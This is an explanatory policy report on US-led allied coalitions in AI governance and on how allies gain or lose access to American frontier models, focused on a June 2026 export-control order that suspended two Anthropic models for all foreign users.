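# Allied coalitions in AI governance and what they can promise their members

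## What access to a frontier model means, and who controls it

Allied coalitions in AI governance are groups of states, usually led by the United States, that cooperate on the security, supply and use of advanced AI. Some are older partnerships that have taken up AI, such as the Five Eyes, through which the United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence. Others are recent, such as Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to coordinate on AI and its supply chains. Unlike its partners, the United States has companies that build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time.

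*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China account for about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. An ally that does not want to depend on China therefore depends on a handful of American companies and on the government that regulates them. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer worldwide. Coalition members would like to know whether membership protects them against a repeat, including for models not yet built. The answer depends a good deal on what "access" means, because people use the word for at least five different arrangements.

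### Who decides

The developer trains the model, chooses who may use it and usually keeps the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer.

A cloud provider rents out computing power and often sells access to a developer's model along with it. The provider can cut a customer off, but it cannot keep offering a model the developer has withdrawn. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in June, businesses using Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier.

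The US government can forbid a developer to serve foreigners. An allied government has far less control over access. It can ban a model at home, pay for access or build data centres, but it has no easy way to make an American company serve its citizens.

### Five kinds of access

Most people and firms have *public use through the developer's servers*. They use an app, or their software sends requests through an API (a channel by which one program calls another). The model's weights stay on those servers. The developer can end this access within the terms of its contracts, and the US government can make it do so within hours. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Customers usually had no contractual remedy because the law required their supplier to stop.

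*Restricted use by approved organisations* covers models that a developer holds back from the public. Approved users are often called trusted partners, though companies and governments have used that term for several different schemes. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gave selected organisations early access to a model with unusual skill in cyber security, and it later grew to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, as Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports. Approved access is in one respect less secure than an ordinary account, because the developer can remove an organisation from the approved list, on its own initiative or because Washington insists. Two anonymous sources told Defense One that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, lost Mythos 5 after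 the June order, though the agency may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements. If they are right, even being part of the US government did not guarantee continued access.

*Pre-release testing* is evaluation of a model by a government body before the developer releases it. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) does this. Testing gives a government valuable early knowledge of what a model can do, but no right to use it in a hospital or a ministry. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists AISI among those who spent the weeks before launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, but Britain still lost the model along with everyone else. The order, as Anthropic describes it, covered any foreign national inside or outside the United States, so on its face it applied to AISI's own staff too. A developer that voluntarily supplies a model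 for testing can also end that access quickly by closing an account.

With *models run on computers inside the ally's territory*, control depends more on who operates the "sovereign" data centre and who holds the weights than on where it is. Where an American company operates the data centre and manages the software, it can probably stop the service about as fast as it could at home, and US law still binds it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes companies that have learned to sell sovereignty as a service, and relays a warning that such offers can disguise continued dependence on the United States. Consistent with that warning, Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70 per cent of projects have a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners are American. The ally's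 own staff could instead run a licensed copy on machines they control. An order from Washington could then stop updates and support at once, but the installed copy would keep working for as long as the ally was willing to run it, provided the software did not need the developer's permission to start.

*Possession of the weights* means that the developer cannot shut off a state's access remotely. American developers do not hand out the weights of their leading closed models, so in practice an ally gets this kind of access from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. Nobody can take back a copy that a state has already stored, but outsiders can cut off access to later models. A developer can stop publishing, and Woodward and Rogoyski mention reports from July 2026 that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese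 open-weight models. They advise keeping lawfully obtained weights and the machines to run them, rather than counting on a download site staying open. They estimate that domestic infrastructure for government and critical services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That would buy a fallback, meaning the models and computing power a state can still use if it loses access to the leading foreign model, but not next year's frontier model.

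### Export controls and the foreign-national rule

In June the US government used an export control, a requirement to get a government licence before transferring certain items abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system for civilian items that also have military uses. The system covers physical goods, software and "technology", which here means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. An export control directive bars the transfer of a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The June directive was a letter notifying one company that it now needed a licence.

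A foreign engineer who studies the plans of a controlled machine in California can take that knowledge home. For that reason, the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* defines an export to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, as well as sending an item out of the country. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export. The rule exempts naturalised citizens and permanent residents, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* explains. A related rule on "deemed re-exports" applies overseas. For example, a British firm that lawfully holds controlled American technology may need another licence before showing it to an employee from a third country.

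The rule can normally give people from allied countries easier access. A company needs a licence to release technology to a foreign national only if it would need one to export the same technology to that person's home country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*. It may therefore need a licence to share technology with a Chinese engineer but not with a Canadian one. The June order dropped this distinction and applied to every foreign person, regardless of their country or how they used the model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this scope unprecedented.

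The order also broadened what counts as an export. Someone who puts a question to a model receives only the answer, not the model's weights or source code. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, but Commerce now treated it as one. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns companies that this treatment can extend to internal tools and automated agents that call the model in the background, so a foreign employee may be "using" a controlled model without knowing it.

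Whether Commerce had the power to do this is open to argument. Mayer Brown points to a bill in Congress that would authorise BIS to regulate remote access, and takes this as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks that authority today. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls it odd that Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China to restrict all foreign nationals. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible. The dispute matters less to an ally than it might seem, because a company with 90 minutes to comply will do so before the courts settle the question.

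An export control on a model's weights differs from a control on its use. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models and gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment. The rule affected whether a developer could install a copy of its model in an allied data centre, but it would not have stopped a user in London from using a model hosted in Virginia. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Woodward and Rogoyski say the administration rescinded it, while Mayer Brown refers only to a policy of not enforcing it. The rule at least shows that American officials know how to write a control that favours allies.

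*The Anthropic episode*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that the June order probably did not target allies. It says officials were worried about safety and had only export controls available, which affected foreigners because export controls apply to them. The models also became unavailable inside the United States. Given what is public, this seems the better account of the motive, but it should not reassure allies much. If the default tool covers all foreigners, allies will lose access whenever officials use it in a hurry, unless someone has agreed an exception beforehand.

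### What the Five Eyes agreement covers

The Five Eyes might seem the natural place for such an exception, since its members already share some of their most closely guarded secrets. The partnership rests on the UKUSA agreement on signals intelligence, which is gathered by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. Britain and the United States signed the agreement in March 1946, Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand joined in 1956, according to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010).

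The Five Eyes members' commitment to share is unusually broad. *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* (Kim and Perlin, 2019) reports that, under the 1955 version of the agreement, members by default share all the signals intelligence they gather, along with their methods, "continuously, currently and without request". Much of the rest is informal. According to a 1993 NSA memorandum, no single document sets out the exchange in sufficient detail, and an earlier review describes a division of labour that grew partly out of personal contact. The legal standing of such arrangements is unclear. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) criticises the US government for being inconsistent about which of its intelligence agreements it treats as binding international agreements and publishes.

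None of this gives a member a right to a company's product, because the parties are intelligence authorities and cannot sign away what belongs to a private firm. The *Outline of British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945) also limits the agreement to communication intelligence, and it forbids passing the results to anyone who would exploit them commercially unless the other side consents. The Outline is a draft that the US Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (ANCIB) and British representatives approved four months before the agreement was signed.

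The best argument for a right to models rests on the exchange of methods. If the NSA uses a frontier model to break codes, the model is arguably one of its methods, and its partners could ask for it. But the 1945 draft lets either side withhold a method when its special interests require it, provided it tells the other side what it is withholding. A separate US-UK security agreement of 1961, quoted by Privacy International, also requires recipients of classified information to respect patents, copyrights and trade secrets. A partner could reasonably expect the model's output, such as a decrypted message, rather than the model itself. The NSA also cannot share a model that it has lost access to.

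The arrangement is also easy to leave. The 1945 draft allowed either party to end it by giving notice. President Truman's authorisation of the same year, which Kim and Perlin reproduce, let his officials "extend, modify or discontinue" the collaboration as American interests required. No court would have enforced the arrangement, and it has lasted eighty years because both sides kept finding it useful.

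On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries issued a joint statement on the cyber risks of AI (Digital Policy Alert, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued statement on cyber risks*, 2026). Agencies can pool their threat assessments on their own authority, but to supply each other with a commercial model they would need the developer's cooperation, and possibly a licence from the US Department of Commerce.

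### What an assurance is

An assurance is a commitment by a state or company that a coalition member will receive something, such as access, notice or consultation. Notice of a cut-off gives a hospital time to move its systems to another model, and consultation gives a government the chance to object, but neither preserves access. The value of an assurance therefore depends on what is promised and which of the five kinds of access it covers. A promise of early testing, for example, does little for a bank that has built its fraud checks on a public API.

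The reliability of a promise of access also depends on who makes it. A developer can promise to serve an ally, but a government order overrides that promise. Even if the US government promises not to issue such an order, the company is not obliged to sell, to keep an old model running or to release the next one abroad. A dependable assurance of continued use would need commitments from both, and probably from the cloud provider too if the ally relies on one. An agreement signed by an intelligence agency does not bind any of these three parties.

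Promises of access also differ in *what happens if they are broken*. A contract may provide for damages, but these often won't cover a withdrawal required by law. The UKUSA agreement has no penalty clause, but each side can respond to a breach by withholding intelligence the other wants, which may well deter breaches better than a clause would. An ally that only buys access to a model cannot retaliate this way unless it supplies something the Americans would miss. Only possession of the weights largely removes this problem, because the supplier has already delivered them. The supplier can still break a promise to provide the next model, which the ally cannot stockpile in advance.

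## Which states form the core

The United States belongs to several overlapping groupings rather than a single AI alliance. Each admits members for a different reason: trust with secrets in the Five Eyes, military cooperation in AUKUS and NATO, economic weight in the G7, and a place in the supply chain in Pax Silica. Which states count as close allies therefore depends on the grouping. For example, Canada is in the Five Eyes but has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration, while Qatar signed it a month after the launch.

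### The older groupings

The Five Eyes alliance has not added a member since 1956. It publishes no admission criteria, and its members have good reason not to admit others because they share so much intelligence by default.

AUKUS is smaller still. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced it in September 2021, mainly to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Its second strand, Pillar Two, covers other military technology, including AI and autonomous systems. The three governments have also loosened arms-export licensing for one another. They have discussed individual Pillar Two projects with Canada, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, but a state that joined one would be a project partner, not a member of AUKUS.

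NATO admits European states by unanimous agreement if they can contribute to the security of the North Atlantic area, and skill in AI is not a criterion. The alliance adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024, but it covers how armed forces should use AI, not who may obtain it. The 32 members include Canada and most of Europe. Geography rules out Australia, Japan and New Zealand, however close their ties to the United States.

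The G7 has no treaty and no written criteria for membership. It began in the 1970s as a meeting of leaders from the largest industrial democracies. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also attends. In 2023 they agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The code covers testing models and reporting on risks, but not whom developers should serve.

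Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who started Pax Silica, thinks the G7 is the wrong body to manage the AI economy. He told the Financial Times that no existing group had that purpose, according to XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. In ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026), he presents the new coalition as a more agile alternative. Helberg is not neutral about his own project, but the G7's membership partly supports his view because it leaves out South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. South Korea makes most of the advanced memory chips that AI needs, Taiwan makes the leading processors, and the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print them.

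### How Pax Silica grew

Seven states signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. This list comes from *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. Other accounts of the launch give longer lists, probably because some governments attended without signing. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, counts the Netherlands as a member from the start, but the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* says the Dutch chose not to sign, despite repeated American approaches.

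Qatar became the eighth signatory on 12 January 2026, MeriTalk reported. The United Arab Emirates followed within days, and India in February. Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway signed in the spring.

Membership then jumped at a summit in Washington in June. The European Union, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed on 23 June, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the Commission signed for the whole EU. The State Department named ten new members that week, bringing the total to 24, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* lists Argentina, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan among the members by then. Italy signed at the end of July, and ITIF counts 25 signatories by August. By November there were 26, according to *Handshakes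 and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Lithuania may also join. Its foreign minister said in September that the country planned to, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

At the same June summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which commits them to little more than supporting innovation-friendly regulation and cooperation on energy, minerals, data centres and research. Signing it does not make a state a member of Pax Silica. Bahrain's ambassador signed although the coalition had not admitted his country, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. Anyone who says Pax Silica has 35 members has probably confused the two documents.

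Pax Silica's membership is clearer than its criteria for admission. The *Pax Silica Declaration* refers to "trusted partners" without defining them and sets out no admission procedure. The Atlantic Council infers from the membership that the United States chose states for their capabilities. Japan and South Korea make chips or the equipment for them, Australia has minerals, Britain and Israel have niches in chip design, Singapore is a hub for data and for American technology firms, and the two Gulf states have energy and capital. Sergio Gor, the US ambassador to India, similarly called the group a "coalition of capabilities", according to Financial Express' *India-US sign Pax Silica declaration*.

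India is an awkward case for this account. The Elcano Royal Institute said India was absent from the launch because, like several countries in South-East Asia, it had no frontier capability in any critical stage of chip production. India signed ten weeks later, too soon for its chip industry to have changed much. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, still rates the country as modest at nearly every layer of the AI supply chain, from chips to cloud services. India's relationship with Washington, however, had changed. Financial Express notes that the two governments had by then agreed the outline of a trade deal and that tensions had eased. It seems likely that a useful capability gets a state considered, while relations with the Trump administration affect whether and when it is admitted.

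### The ten signatories of November 2026

On 15 November 2026 a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets out a common understanding of the technologies and infrastructure that members should protect. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), a reprint of the State Department's announcement, lists the signatories as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. They plan five working groups, including one on "super intelligence security and resilience". VOA explains that "super intelligence" here means what most people call AI. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months.

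The ten states that The Standard calls the "core partners" appear to be the first ten that signed the original declaration, and they met at an event called the Founders Retreat. Early signing explains the grouping at least as well as the idea that Washington picked its closest friends. The only real complication is Greece. Sengupta, in *'Historic milestone': India-US sign declaration on key AI initiative 'Pax Silica'*, gives a State Department list from February that already includes Greece, but both ABC Color and XYZ.pl report that it signed in June. If the group simply consists of the earliest members, we can infer less about American trust from a state's absence than we might think.

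The group may also grow. Helberg told the Financial Times that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission would sign the following week, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. There appears to be no later report that any of them did, and The Standard's editorial, published the week after the leaders' summit in Shenzhen, still gives ten signatories, so ten is the safer count for now. The group currently has no EU member, and would become considerably more European if those four signed.

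Neither Canada nor New Zealand is among the ten, and neither has signed the original declaration. Canada took part in the launch as a guest, and Sengupta's list for February includes it among the non-signatory participants, along with Taiwan and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies. Canada is also not on The National's list of members in June. New Zealand appears on none of these lists, even as a guest.

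If Pax Silica selects for capability, New Zealand's absence makes sense, because the country makes little that the AI supply chain needs. Canada's absence is harder to explain, because it has large mineral reserves and its own AI developer, Cohere. The Elcano Royal Institute counts Canada as part of the coalition's answer to Chinese dominance in mining. The reason is more likely political. *Canada-Germany AI declaration signals further drift away from U.S*, from Global News, reports that the Canadian government was trying to reduce its economic reliance on the United States, and that the American president had suggested a 100 per cent tariff if Canada made a major trade deal with China. In February 2026, Canada and Germany set up a Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce strategic dependence in technology.

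Canada has since joined Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway in the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration that the United States has not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. These ties do not prevent a state from joining Pax Silica, since Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway have them and have also joined. It remains unclear whether Ottawa declined to sign Pax Silica or Washington never pressed it to.

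### The eighteen partners of January 2025

The Biden administration had already given an official answer to which states belong in the core. Its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which covered exports of model weights, also divided the world into three tiers for exports of advanced AI chips. The top tier contained the United States and eighteen partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could have bought chips largely without individual licences. Most of the world fell into the second tier, with licence requirements and limits on quantity, while China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could have bought almost nothing.

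The list included every Five Eyes partner and every other member of the G7, but only twelve of the United States' 31 NATO allies. Poland, for instance, was in the second tier. Only ten of the 27 EU members made the list, and Brussels objected to the unequal treatment. Officials mainly considered whether a state would keep American technology from leaking to China, which a mutual defence treaty did not guarantee.

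India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE were in the rule's second tier. The Atlantic Council reports that India, Singapore and the UAE resented the idea that the United States had to keep them at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration dropped the rule, and by November 2026 all five states were among the ten signatories in San Francisco. Their reliability had probably not changed much in 22 months, but the new administration cared more about what they could contribute.

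The two lists also differ in legal force. The Diffusion Rule would have been binding, so an exporter could have looked up a customer's country to see whether the sale needed a licence. The Pax Silica Declaration is non-binding, and the Elcano Royal Institute points out that it neither creates nor removes any agreement between states or with their companies. If the rule had survived, a place among the eighteen would therefore have been worth more than a signature on the declaration.

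### Where the memberships overlap

The table groups states that have the same memberships. It covers the states that matter most for the comparison, not every member of each grouping.

| State | Five Eyes | AUKUS | NATO | G7 | Eighteen partners (2025) | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wrote the rule | Yes | Yes |
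| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Guest | No |
| New Zealand | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Japan | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Expected |
| Italy | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
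| France | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through the EU | No |
| Netherlands, Sweden | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Expected |
| Finland, Norway | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Taiwan | No | No | No | No | Yes | Guest | No |
| India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, UAE | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Britain is the only partner that appears in every column. Australia is absent only from the NATO and G7 columns, for reasons unrelated to AI. If there is a core that does not depend on the choice of criterion, it is these two states and the United States, the three members of AUKUS.

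Outside those three, there are two cores. Canada is in all the older groupings except AUKUS but has signed neither of the new declarations. India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE have signed both but belong to none of the older groupings and were not among the eighteen. Japan and South Korea come closest to belonging to both cores, because the Biden administration trusted them with chips and the Trump administration wants their factories.

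Counting memberships can mislead, though, because NATO's treaty promises collective defence while the San Francisco Declaration only states a common purpose. The June order made no distinction between Britain, which appears in every column, and a state that appears in none. The coalition held its summit the same month. When The National asked the State Department about the restrictions, a representative replied that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that Pax Silica rested on that understanding. Members could reasonably conclude that the United States did not think the order broke any promise it had made to them.

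### A small core or a wide one

The argument for a small core is strongest when members share something they cannot take back. Expelling a member that let a model's weights leak would not undo the leak, and each new member is another place a leak could start. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak in a given year. With five members, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent, and with 26 it is about 23 per cent. In practice, members are not equally careful, and the Five Eyes have had decades to vet staff and agree on handling rules, so the gap could well be larger.

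Pax Silica's membership partly supports this worry. Kazakhstan also belongs to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the rival body that China launched in July 2026. The Elcano Royal Institute mentions advanced chips being smuggled to China through the UAE, though it also names Taiwan, which was one of the eighteen favoured partners, as a route.

However, diplomatic contact with Beijing is a poor test of a state's reliability, and how well the state enforces its controls on technology matters more. Within days of the San Francisco signing, Australia agreed to hold a dialogue on AI safety with China, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of practical cooperation in healthcare and manufacturing, The Standard reports. The United States was itself working on a channel for it and China to warn each other of serious AI incidents, according to VOA.

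A small core gives up industrial strength. The Five Eyes countries lack the Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory and Taiwanese processors that frontier AI depends on. A group limited to the most trusted states would still have to buy these things from outsiders, who would then have less reason to coordinate with it on security. Exclusion also does diplomatic harm. WAICO started with 29 members and quickly reached 37, most of them in the developing world. The Elcano Royal Institute had warned that leaving such countries out would give China an opening to sell them its own hardware.

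The wide model addresses much of this, because a state that supplies something scarce has a reason to stay and the United States has a reason to keep it content. But even 26 signatories cannot yet cover the whole supply chain. China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of around 70 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by The Standard. The Atlantic Council argued that Australia and India could not meet the coalition's mineral needs alone, and that the coalition should help mineral-producing countries build their own refineries. Argentina's entry in June widened the supply base somewhat, but refineries take years to build.

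A wide coalition loses agreement on hard questions. On the same trip to Washington on which he announced that the Netherlands was joining Pax Silica, the Dutch trade minister lobbied against the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict ASML's sales and servicing in China. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) describes the coalition as a forum in which the two governments can negotiate that dispute, not a settlement of it. Members chosen for what they supply will often disagree with Washington about which customers they may serve.

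A place earned by capability may also be less secure than it looks, because it depends on the capability staying scarce, whereas a habit of sharing secrets can survive a change in the market. The Elcano Royal Institute's analysis, written before the June order, predicted that in a disruption the United States would give "allies" inside the coalition priority over "clients" who only buy from it. The institute was mainly thinking of chips, and the prediction may yet hold for them, but it failed for models in June.

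The United States could coordinate minerals and chips with a wide group of countries while sharing its most sensitive models with a small one. The Diffusion Rule was the last public attempt to define such groups in law, and the Trump administration has not published a general list to replace it. An official who wanted to exempt allies from the next hurried order would have no obvious list to copy. Using the Five Eyes would leave out Japan and South Korea, while using the Pax Silica signatories would include Kazakhstan and leave out Canada.

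## How access to released models is granted and withdrawn

The United States has no public list of favoured countries, so an ally's access to a new American model depends on decisions about that model alone. The developer chooses who may use it. The US government may test the model before release and influence who gets it early, and the Commerce Department can restrict exports at any time. Allied governments can lobby at each stage but have no formal say.

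### The developer's choice

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, runs alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests about cyber security. Anthropic set these to refuse some harmless requests too, as a margin for error. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, which makes it more useful both to people who defend computer networks and to people who attack them, so Anthropic supplied it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing.

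Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that Glasswing's members had been using an earlier Mythos model to repair weaknesses in their own systems. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* describes a plan to add 150 organisations in over 15 countries, so the total may exceed the roughly 150 that Defense One gives. OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cyber security model.

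This arrangement benefited allies by letting them deal with the company directly. The EU negotiated with Anthropic for weeks, and in early June the company offered it access to Mythos, according to Chatham House. But a developer can offer access to one ally and not to another.

### What the executive order asks for

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differs slightly, but in a way that matters to allies, from news reports, which usually say the order asks developers to let the government test their models for 30 days before public release.

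Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model before the public does. An allied agency chosen as a partner could still get the model a month after its American counterpart. An agency that isn't chosen would have to wait for the public release, for which the order sets no deadline.

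The process is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Chatham House reports that the testing period was originally 90 days and that officials shortened it after lobbying.

The order does not mention allies. Its stated purpose for early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and the intended users it describes elsewhere are American, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It does not bar foreign organisations from becoming trusted partners, but it gives nobody a right they could enforce against the United States. The order provides for sharing the test results only with developers and researchers, even though the Five Eyes partners routinely receive classified American material.

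Officials had 60 days to work out the details. Fortune (2026) reported that on 4 August they went over the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The White House does not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment, and the British government did not respond. Even American companies seem unsure how to join, judging by The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

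Keeping the technical threshold secret is defensible, since a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. The security purpose of hiding whether Britain or Japan is eligible is less clear.

### Who picks the early recipients

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an improvised version of this process before the framework was ready. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release, which it called a "short-term step" (quoted in Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to a report quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. The delay of about two weeks was much less disruptive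 than what happened to Anthropic, because OpenAI's customers had not yet started to rely on the model.

On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House had begun to decide which organisations could have the newest models. One source said future rollouts would need explicit government approval of the partners involved. CNBC also reported that the White House would exercise this control through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities launched that week. A White House official denied this and said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, presents the change as fact but relies on the CNBC report, so her article does not independently confirm it.

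The executive order gives some support to both accounts. It creates the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and the White House (2026) describes Gold Eagle in similar terms. The order does not list choosing who receives a model among the clearinghouse's tasks. But it separately invites developers to choose partners with the government, and developers have a strong reason to accept the government's preferences. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they do not follow the voluntary process. After what happened to Anthropic, most developers would probably feel obliged to comply with a government request.

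An ally that wants early access may have to persuade the White House as well as the developer. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that in September, Anthropic's next restricted model, Mythos 5.1, was available only to a set of US organisations, so AISI had no access.

### The legal power to cut off access

Ten days after the executive order disclaimed compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. The two are legally compatible because the order says only that its own section on frontier models does not authorise such a requirement, and a later clause preserves departments' existing powers.

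According to Mayer Brown, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two legal powers in his letter of 12 June. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on military-intelligence users, lets the bureau notify a particular company that it needs a licence. BIS can send this notice, known as an "is informed" letter, confidentially.

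An "is informed" letter is quick to issue because few people have to agree to it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler testified that they do not have to approve these letters, and that this one had no interagency review. Allied governments would normally take objections to an export control to the State Department, which also runs Pax Silica. Its officials may have had no chance to raise the effect on allies before the letter went out.

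Allies have no clear right to notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (18 June 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believe the 2018 Act requires. If they are right, the department should have given some public warning, though not one specifically for allies. They also asked who in the administration could decide to restore access, so foreign embassies probably did not know whom to contact either.

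The Commerce Department has discretion over exemptions. Because the directive created a licence requirement rather than an outright ban, the department could have licensed access for particular countries. But the requirement applied to Anthropic, so an ally would have needed the company to apply on its behalf.

The export regulations let people directly harmed by a BIS decision appeal to the under secretary. Even if a foreign government could use this procedure, it would have been asking Kessler, the under secretary, to overturn a letter signed by his boss.

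The remaining option is the American courts, where Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to set aside the directive, partly on the ground that using a model remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* supports this argument by comparing the model to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The rule on deemed exports covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A person who sends questions to Fable 5 sees even less of how it works than an engineer with a program's object code.

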